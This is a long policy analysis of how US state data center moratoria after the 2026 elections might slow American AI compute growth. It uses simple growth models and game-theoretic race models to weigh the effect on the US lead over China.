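| Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 to mid-2020 | Designated zones and caps on power use |
| Singapore | 2019 to early 2022 | Small amounts of new capacity, awarded by competition |
| Dublin | About 2021 to December 2025 | New connections for data centers that supply matching generation or storage |
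| Netherlands, very large sites only | February 2022, for nine months | A ban on such sites outside two northern municipalities |

The halts lasted between nine months and about four years, and none ended with a return to the old rules. Governments used the time to work out conditions, as New York is doing now. In Dublin, the grid operator had said it did not expect to connect new data centers before 2028, but regulators reached a compromise before then.

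Even a long halt didn't stop data center growth in Ireland. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity use rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, because companies kept filling buildings that already had grid contracts. Singapore's halt pushed much construction across the border to Johor, Malaysia, which had hardly any data centers in 2021 and became one of Southeast Asia's largest markets within a few years. In the Netherlands, Meta gave up a huge planned site at Zeewolde after local and national opposition. All three countries are small enough for neighbors to absorb what they turned away, but capacity lost in Texas would be harder to replace.

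Europe moved away from restricting AI in 2025 and 2026. The European Commission set a goal in April 2025 of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, and in November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Transformer reports that a June 2026 plan to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology companies repeated the tripling goal. Britain created "AI growth zones" with faster planning and grid connections. The EU kept its safety obligations for the most capable models, which require developers to assess and reduce risks but do not limit how fast they train. European governments worry more about having too little AI infrastructure than too much, so a European slowdown is unlikely for now.

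### Counting projects and counting power

Counts of delayed or cancelled data center projects rose quickly in 2026. In January, S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) reported that developers had delayed or cancelled 20 projects in recent months. By early August, S&P's count was more than 145, the vast majority due to public opposition, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fox Business. Data Center Watch separately counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, according to GlobeSt's *Community resistance drives new data center legislation* (2026).

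These counts are a better measure of the opposition's reach than of its effect on compute. A project delayed by two months counts the same as one that its developer abandons, and a small site counts the same as a gigawatt campus. Some of the projects were also unlikely to be built anyway. Goldman Sachs explains that developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site. The Texas grid queue, which this practice inflates, held 474 gigawatts in August, but the research firm BNEF expected data centers to add only about 1.2 gigawatts there between spring 2026 and early 2027, according to Utility Dive.

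Data centers are also delayed for reasons unrelated to politics. Historically, only about 72 percent of those due to open within a year opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs. Shortages of parts and workers were the most common causes of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covers a February forecast that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late because of opposition, scarce power and scarce grid equipment. If a site would have waited nine months for a transformer anyway, a six-month moratorium might not delay it further.

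US data center power capacity has so far kept growing, by nearly 30 percent in 2026 up to late November, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The article says Goldman Sachs expects that another 52 gigawatts could come online in 2028, though new policies after the election might moderate this growth. An earlier dip in construction did not stop the boom. 10/12 Industry Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* reports that capacity under construction fell from 6.35 to 5.99 gigawatts during 2025 and that developers turned to markets with more available land.

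The election mostly affects data center capacity in 2028. Builders have already started on most data centers due in 2027, and a typical one takes 18 to 24 months to finish once it has permits. A permit withheld in early 2027 would therefore reduce capacity in late 2028 or early 2029, when the moratorium may already be over.

SemiAnalysis expects Texas to provide 41 percent of new US capacity in 2028, Curi reports, up from the figure of close to 30 percent it published earlier in 2026. The firm warned that a hold of more than six months would cause extended delays there. With Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, where Democrats also won, the share of 2028 capacity that could face delays rises to nearly two-thirds. That is an upper limit, because Georgia's governor-elect has promised accountability but has not called for a halt. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s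 Planned Data Centers*, gives a lower total for all the newly elected governors together and does not expect the boom to end. Goldman Sachs's estimate is between the two, with moratoria affecting about 45 percent of planned growth in US capacity.

### Turning lost capacity into months

A percentage of lost capacity is hard to compare with a lead measured in months, but a simple model can convert one into the other. Let g be the factor by which computing capacity would grow in a year without restrictions, and s the share of that year's addition that restrictions remove. Starting from a capacity of 1:

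capacity after a year = 1 + (g − 1) × (1 − s)

months behind = 12 × ln(g ÷ capacity after a year) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which the formula uses because growth compounds. Suppose capacity would have grown 2.5-fold in a year and restrictions remove 45 percent of the addition, taking Goldman's figure at its worst. Capacity then grows by 0.825 times its starting level instead of 1.5 times, and ends the year at 1.825 times that level instead of 2.5. On the original schedule it would have passed 1.825 after a little less than eight months, so the country would be about four months behind.

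Most of the model's assumptions exaggerate the loss. It counts every site that a moratorium touches as lost for the whole year, although many would open a few months late. It also assumes that a shortage of buildings limits growth. If chips are scarcer, the ones meant for a blocked site will go into another building, and nothing is lost. The head of TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, has said he worries that supply won't meet demand for "a long time", Transformer reports.

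One assumption, however, makes the model underestimate the slowdown in frontier AI. The model treats the blocked sites as typical, but the gigawatt projects in Texas belong disproportionately to companies that build frontier models. Losing those projects would hurt frontier AI more than losing the same amount of ordinary data center space.

Leakage lowers the figure further. The table uses the same 45 percent and varies the share of blocked capacity that companies replace on time.

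| Share of blocked capacity replaced on time | Capacity after a year | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 4.1 |
| A quarter | 1.99 | 3.0 |
| Half | 2.16 | 1.9 |
| Three quarters | 2.33 | 0.9 |

Companies have three main ways to replace lost computing capacity. They can build in other states, and those that applied in several regions already have a second choice. They can build or rent abroad, which adds to the company's capacity but not the country's. They can also put new chips into existing buildings, since each generation does more computing with the same power. This needs no zoning vote and often no new grid connection, though newer chips may need better cooling.

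Companies would find it difficult to replace all of the lost capacity within a year. Other states have their own power shortages, and a site still at the application stage in early 2027 would open too late to help in 2028. If companies replaced between a quarter and three quarters of the lost capacity, one year of severe restrictions would delay AI progress by about one to three months. This estimate rests on a judgment about leakage, which nobody has measured on this scale.

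If the halt lasted a second year and again blocked 45 percent of planned additions, with no leakage, capacity would be about six months behind schedule. If the losses continued forever and builders completed the rest of their plans, capacity would settle at 55 percent of the planned level, or just under eight months behind schedule at this rate of growth. The gap could keep widening if investors responded by cutting their plans elsewhere.

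Frontier models also improve through better methods, so a hardware shortage delays them less than it delays hardware. At the low end of the range Barnett cites, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in hardware, that is a 7.5-fold improvement a year. At that rate, the four-month hardware shortfall would set models back by about two months. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so the shortfall would slow that work too. The delay is probably between two and four months, before any leakage.

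### Why customers may feel a shortage before researchers do

When AI companies have fewer chips than planned, they have to choose between cutting training, research experiments and service to customers.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and expects 250 in a year, with 100 for research and training and 150 for customers. Restrictions leave it with 182.5. If it protects research and training, it has 82.5 units for customers, 45 percent less than planned. Its next model still arrives on schedule, but customers face higher prices, slower service and tighter limits on use, probably starting with people who don't pay.

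A company has good reason to make this choice if it fears that a rival will release a better model. It can raise prices for a few months and keep most of its customers, but it may lose them for good if its model falls behind. Training is also easier to relocate because it can run wherever there is power, while a chatbot's users notice if its servers are far away or overloaded. The rules could therefore do nearly the opposite of what opponents of frontier AI want, by making existing models more expensive while companies keep training stronger ones.

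Two things limit how long a company can do this. First, customers pay for part of the training, and the investors who pay for the rest want sales to grow, so a lasting shortage of capacity for customers would eventually reduce the budget for new models. Second, the moratoriums' size thresholds restrict training more than serving customers. New York's order exempts data centers under 50 megawatts, and a company can serve many customers from sites of that size, but a frontier training run needs a much larger site or several sites linked by fast connections.

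## Models of a race in which one side slows down

The strategic harm from delaying American AI by a few months depends partly on how China responds, which game theory can be used to study. Game theorists list each side's options, assign a number (a payoff) to each outcome for how much each side values it, and look for combinations of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

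### Three simple games

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or slow down. The table gives invented payoffs for one country, and its rival's follow the same pattern.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival slows down | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It slows down, the rival races | 1 | 1 | 2 |

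In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If outcomes are scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), both countries race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. A country that slows down alone falls from 2 to 1 and raises its rival from 2 to 4, so the rival has no reason to follow.

In the stag hunt, each side does best by matching its rival. Slowing down alone still lowers a side's payoff by one point at first, but a rival that expects the slowdown to last does better by joining it (4) than by continuing to race (3). With these payoffs, slowing down is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to slow down too.

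In the last column, slowing down alone raises a country's payoff from 1 to 2, even though the country may lose its lead.

Researchers disagree about which game best describes an AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses security by this measure, but only because the measure leaves out the danger of an accident. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

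Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the payoffs from their components, which makes it easier to see what the disagreement is about. In Gan's example, a country values survival at 1 and control of advanced AI at 4. If only one country advances, it gets all of that control; otherwise each expects half. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. After development costs, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 3.2 from advancing alone, 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a mutual race and 0.6 from holding back alone.

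However, Gan notes that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control, and changing them changes the game. If survival is worth more than 3, a country does better by holding back when its rival races, because joining in would double the risk of catastrophe. If survival is worth more than 8, the country does better by holding back whatever its rival does. People who accept the same facts about AI can therefore disagree about whether a unilateral slowdown is foolish if they weigh catastrophe against defeat differently.

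These games treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a capability gap between them and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both countries consider losing control of AI costly enough, both pause. If they fear it less and have nearly equal capabilities, both race. In another case, the leader is confident enough to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Each is making its best choice, so the leader's example won't persuade the laggard to stop.

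### A lead as a budget for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is the enmity between teams, and when it equals 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

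If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader always wins, and it chooses

s = Δ ÷ e

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum safety level of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, it can afford a level of 0.6. The lead works like a budget that the leader spends on caution, so a slowdown that shrinks the lead early in the race leaves less to spend at the end.

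The result in the same model changes if a law forces the leader to be careful. Suppose the law holds the leader to a safety level of 0.8, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1. The second team can then win with a safety level just below 0.5. It overtakes the leader, but the chance of disaster is about 50 percent instead of 70, because the second team can be more careful when the leader is slower.

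Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also show how information affects the risk. In the table, capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 2, so differences in capability can matter twice as much as differences in safety.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
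| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain by cutting corners on safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that when countries learn how capable their rivals are, those that are nearly level drastically reduce safety, but those that are far apart compete less. On balance, the race is safer when countries know their rivals' capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small advantage makes victory much more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, which helps explain why knowing rivals' capabilities looks worse there.

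*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), the journal version of the same research, points out that a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. If American officials wrongly believed, as many Americans do, that China already leads in AI, they would resist a slowdown that the actual US lead could absorb.

### When a rival cuts corners

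*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a country that is behind becomes reckless. In its model, two countries gradually learn about a risky technology and repeatedly decide whether to deploy it. The most powerful version a country can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both countries. A weaker version, which it understands better, is safer. Both countries would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

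A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't greatly mind losing. But if it is hostile and its inferior technology works fairly well, it deploys early despite the risk. Catching up makes this laggard safer, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. A leader's slowdown could therefore reduce the danger from a hostile, capable laggard by letting it catch up, but it increases the danger if the laggard is weak or only moderately hostile.

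Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, both countries avoid the most powerful version if deploying it carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If research cuts that risk to 15 percent, both countries deploy it at every stage. A short slowdown that makes a dangerous system only slightly safer could have the same effect.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only when the leading company's capability is ahead of safety research. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, both companies race. When it is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.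 At intermediate levels, lasting restraint and an endless race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

In one intermediate example, the leader slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both companies stay safe indefinitely. If the rival races on, the leader has given up its advantage for a brief period of safety. It earns 0.3396 in total, measured against its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make a profit-maximizing company race.

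Gan uses a two-country model to estimate the combined risk. The follower starts six months behind and always races. The scenario is pessimistic, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe even for a single country developing AI at full speed, so the differences between the rows matter more than the risk levels themselves.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if the danger lasts until both finish |
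|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research chips to safety work | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits research to 5% of its compute throughout, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down only when monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The pause lowers the risk far more when the leader uses the time for safety research, but a data center moratorium does not require companies to do that. The risk ceiling raises the risk because it slows the leader late in the race, when its systems are most capable and dangerous, and lets an unrestricted rival catch up then.

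The middle column also depends on the strong assumption that the winner can somehow end the danger from its rival's AI. Without that assumption, even a year's pause devoted to safety lowers the risk by only five percentage points. A leader's caution therefore does the most good if the leader has a comfortable lead, spends the time on safety and can protect everyone by finishing first. A rival can cancel the benefit if it is capable and hostile enough to cut corners, or if it catches up just as AI becomes most dangerous.

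### A worked example of a shrinking lead

A simple equation shows how a slowdown changes the lead itself:

dG/dt = (1 − s)a − b − kG

G is the lead in months, and dG/dt is how fast it changes. The leader's normal speed is a, and s is the share by which it slows down. The rival's own research proceeds at speed b. The rival also closes a share k of the gap each month by copying from the leader, which includes reading published research, hiring people and training on the leader's models. Gan uses an equation of the same form but measures the gap in capability instead of months.

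Take a = 1, b = 0.7 and k = 0.05. These values are an illustration, not an estimate for any country. The lead stops changing when dG/dt is zero, which gives a resting lead of

G* = ((1 − s)a − b) ÷ k = (1 − 0.7) ÷ 0.05 = 6 months

If the leader then slows down by a share s, its lead after t months is

G(t) = G* + (6 − G*)e^(−kt)

where G* is the new resting lead. A 20 percent slowdown lowers G* to 2. The lead falls to about 4.2 months after a year and approaches 2 months in the long run. A 40 percent slowdown makes G* negative, and the rival passes the leader after about 28 months. The dividing line is 30 percent, where the leader moves at the speed of the rival's own research.

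The lead shrinks more slowly than simple subtraction would give, because the rival slows down too. The rival's speed is b + kG, which starts at 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. As the lead shrinks, the rival has less to copy, and at a lead of 2 months its speed is only 0.8. During the first year of a 20 percent slowdown, the leader makes 9.6 months of normal progress and the rival makes 11.4, compared with the 12 it would make at its starting speed.

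The result depends heavily on how much the rival copies. Copying supplies 30 percent of the rival's initial progress in the example above and 81 percent in Gan's scenario. The table uses the 81 percent share in the same equation, with b = 0.19 and k = 0.135 so that the lead again starts at 6 months.

| Leader's slowdown | Lead if 30% of the rival's progress is copying | Lead if 81% is copying |
|---|---|---|
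| 20%, after a year | 4.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 20%, in the long run | 2 months | 4.5 months |
| 40%, in the long run | Rival passes after 28 months | 3 months |
| Complete halt | Rival passes after 7 months | Rival passes after 12 months |

If the leader stops, a rival that depends on copying loses most of its speed as it catches up, but one with strong research of its own keeps advancing. The transfer argument therefore requires evidence of how much of China's progress comes from its own research, as well as evidence that China is close behind.

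Severe state restrictions are estimated to cause a delay of one to three months over a year, which is a slowdown of about 8 to 25 percent. With the original values, a 6-month lead would shrink to between 5.2 and 3.7 months. The lead would start to recover once the restrictions ended, as long as the leader returned to full speed.

### Where the example could mislead

The equation assumes constant speeds, but AI may increasingly speed up AI research. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that range in the last 3 months. A rival six months behind on the same path would trail by about 6 percent of the range at the start and about 70 percent when the leader finished. An early slowdown would therefore give up little of the leader's advantage in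 capability, while the same slowdown near the end could let the rival reach decisive capabilities first.

Theft could also matter more than the pace of research. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in holding back competitors, says that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier by evading export controls and by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It argues that stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In the worked example, halving k to 0.025 doubles the resting lead to 12 months but does not change the 30 percent limit, which depends only on the rival's own research. If a spy stole the leader's best model and the rival could use it fully, the lead would fall from 6 months to zero. A year later, a leader at full speed would have rebuilt only 2.7 months of it, so one complete theft would reduce the lead more than a year of a 20 percent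 slowdown would.

Sudden discoveries make a small lead riskier than the equation implies. A rival that finds a method worth 4 months of progress would overtake a leader whose lead has shrunk to 2 months, but not one that is still 6 months ahead. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of such a discovery each year, a leader that keeps its lead at 2 months has about a 41 percent chance of losing it at least once in five years. The leader could make discoveries too, but a slowdown that limited its experiments would make them less likely.

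Slowing the leader can have less effect when more countries are in the race. Suppose a third country is 3 months behind the leader and the rival is 6 months behind. If the leader slows enough for the third country to pass it, the rival can copy from the new leader instead. Stafford and colleagues found that a third competitor also changes which kind of race is safest. With moderate hostility and fairly effective technology, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

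The closest numerical evidence on the effect of more competitors is a model of companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026). Three companies each start by spending half their compute on research. If one of them nearly stops, the other two still spend 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if a rule binds all three. A national restriction would bind every American company, so it would achieve more than one company's restraint. But it would not bind foreign competitors, and some American companies might move their work abroad.

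A slowdown that voters impose has no reliable end date. In the worked example, a 40 percent slowdown that officials repeal after a year leaves a lead of 2.4 months, which recovers to 4 months a year later. If the slowdown lasts just over two years, the rival passes the leader. Neither side would know at the start which would happen. A rival that expected a long slowdown might invest more. If that raised its speed from 0.7 to 0.8, a lasting 20 percent slowdown would erase the whole lead in the long run. Companies in the restricted country might also cut back before the rules were clear, as American stem cell scientists apparently did in 2001.

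Uncertainty also affects whether the rival slows down in return. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company holds back because it expects the other to resume racing otherwise. A president who needed Congress to repeal a moratorium could not carry out that threat quickly. If a governor could lift the restriction with a signature, the threat would be more credible, but the rival would have less reason to believe the slowdown would last.

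## Whether democratic restraint hands AI leadership to rivals

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter". Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, notes that he spoke a few weeks before a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that President Trump had issued similar warnings, mostly aimed at people who wanted to restrict data centers or slow AI development.

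House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on September 13 that "China will overlap us" if the government starts regulating AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). But he also said companies should slow down if they wanted to, and a voluntary slowdown of the same length would shrink the US lead just as much. Johnson's position makes more sense as a preference for flexibility, since companies could speed up again as soon as a Chinese rival came close, while Congress would have to repeal a law.

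David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has objected on different grounds, which do not depend on competition with China. According to Axios, he called the legislation that Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up protecting the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win either by providing the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on which everyone else builds, or by being first to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Leavy thinks Amodei's proposals would hurt a country's chances of doing both. The proposals depend on a model's owner being able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded one Chinese model family, Qwen,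 three billion times in six months.

The strongest version of the argument holds that a lost lead might be permanent. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, contrasts AI with the Cold War, when the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of its own. Better AI helps to build the next generation of AI, so falling behind might make it "impossible for you to ever catch up", in the words of Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons and would profit from a faster race. Aschenbrenner made a related case in *Situational Awareness*, predicting that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He added that a larger lead would make the United States safer, because a country in a close race has no time for caution.

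### Whether China would keep going

China would almost certainly continue developing AI if the United States slowed down alone. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and report serious incidents to each other. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The Chinese public is also much less worried about AI than Americans are, so Beijing faces little of the domestic pressure that delayed genetically modified rice.

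China restricts AI mainly to control information and protect its own technology. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, which covers political content among other things. In October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. Neither policy limits the size of the models Chinese companies may train.

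The 2025 "AI Plus" plan from China's State Council set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, not for reaching superintelligence. Brookings describes Chinese officials and companies as competing in several areas of AI at once, with most of their attention on efficient models and adoption. If that is right, an American slowdown in frontier AI development would change little of what China is trying to do.

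An American slowdown could still slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give several examples of such copying. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Sometimes a rival only needs to know that a method works. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but DeepSeek released a comparable Chinese model four months later.

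American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. A successful crackdown would lengthen the American lead, but a unilateral slowdown would then erode that lead faster, because Chinese developers who relied less on copying American models would slow down less when American companies did.

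### Whether China could use the opening

An American slowdown would not directly give Chinese companies more chips, which are what they lack most. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a congressional committee that shortages of computing power and capital were holding back Chinese developers, especially startups. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual spending.

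China can't easily make up the difference at home. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. Most of the American chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there would end this advantage.

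Smuggling fills part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

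Electricity is a much smaller problem for China. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of capacity, roughly a third of all American capacity. American developers can buy the best chips but struggle to find power and permits. A moratorium on data centers therefore worsens an existing American weakness and does not change China's main weakness, its limited access to those chips.

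### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead differ because they measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. A lag calculated on release day is therefore shorter than one calculated just before the next release.

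This comparison leaves out private models, and American companies have some that are much stronger than their public ones. It also measures general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. The best open-weight model on those tasks was China's GLM-5.3. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts American developers' overall lead at six to nine months.

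Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each could complete. It also found that open models were improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Ahmed's forecast points the other way, so it is unclear whether the gap will shrink without any American restraint.

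The compute gap is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. Wang's figure is seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten.

China has some advantages in deployment, meaning how widely people and businesses use AI. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, emphasizes Chinese strength in robotics and manufacturing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, though most of them use little advanced AI. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how Chinese developers also reach customers for their models through the American chips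 and cloud services that give the United States its advantage.

| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of public models | US ahead by 3 months | Raschka |
| Length of tasks that models complete | Closed models ahead by 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | Closed models ahead by 6–7 months | Barry |
| Leading developers overall | US ahead by 6–9 months | Hoover Institution |
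| Total AI computing power | US ahead 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Downloads of open-weight models | China ahead | Leavy |

A year of severe state restrictions would probably set the United States back one to three months. That would erase between a third and nearly all of its lead on Raschka's measure, but no more than half on Wang's. Even if the lead in public models disappeared, American companies would still have several times as many chips to rebuild it with.

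### Forethought's case that the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, argues that the compute advantage matters more than the lead in models. He uses "pacing" to mean holding frontier AI research below its maximum speed while companies continue to serve customers, for example by capping the compute they spend on research.

A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. More compute allows more experiments at once and more AI systems working as researchers, but doubling it does not double the pace, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. This is close to a square-root rule:

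research speed advantage = √(compute advantage) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9

The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, then match China's research pace with less than a third of its own compute. It could instead extend its lead by using twice as much compute for research as China, and still have plenty left over.

The other part of the argument concerns how much AI each country can run. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and China uses half a unit for research. If one American program matched that, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched it, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Parrack counts this as an advantage in AI labor, which could include several defensive systems for every Chinese system that attacks. The comparison assumes the two countries'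 systems are about equally good. A much better Chinese model might defeat a larger number of weaker American ones.

A limit on data centers would erode the advantage this argument depends on. The table applies the square-root rule to a loss of 45 percent of planned capacity, using the same growth rate as the earlier estimate of months lost. It assumes that none of the lost capacity is replaced elsewhere, that the ratio would otherwise stay at 9 to 1, and that leading companies lose the same share as everyone else.

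| Restriction on US data centers | US compute relative to China's | Research speed advantage of a leading US company | US compute left over relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 1.9 | 17 |
| One year | 6.6 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Every year, in the long run | 5.0 | 1.4 | 9 |

The United States stays ahead in every row, so even a long moratorium would not by itself give China the compute lead. But it would use up the margin the United States needs for a deliberate research slowdown.

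*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a rule that would slow research without reducing the number of chips. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and a cap would limit research on new capabilities. In one illustration, a company cuts that research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. A moratorium could easily shift compute the other way, because a company short of chips has reason to protect its research by cutting what it uses to serve customers.

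If the company began with 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's compute and both had spent the same share on this research, the cut would leave them almost even (3.5 × 19 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.04). Adding a year of severe data center restrictions would leave the American company with only about three quarters as much research compute as its rival. A country could probably sustain one of these policies for a while, but combining them would be much riskier.

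### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. Suppose one American company has a quarter of all American compute, or 2.25 times China's total. If China put all its chips into one project, the company would still work 1.5 times as fast as that project by the square-root rule, and the project would leave no compute for Chinese customers. After years of data center restrictions, though, the company would be only about 1.1 times as fast as the pooled Chinese project, and theft or a good idea could easily outweigh that lead.

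Another objection is that export controls might fail. If China doubled its compute by buying or renting restricted chips, the American compute advantage would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. But if a third of China's compute is smuggled, the advantage would have been about 13.5:1 without the smuggling, so better enforcement could offset much of what a moratorium took away.

Domestic restrictions could also put more strain on export controls. A chip meant for a cancelled site in Texas will probably go to another data center, possibly one abroad that rents computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, but it is too recent to judge. If the rule has large gaps, a moratorium at home could indirectly increase China's access to compute.

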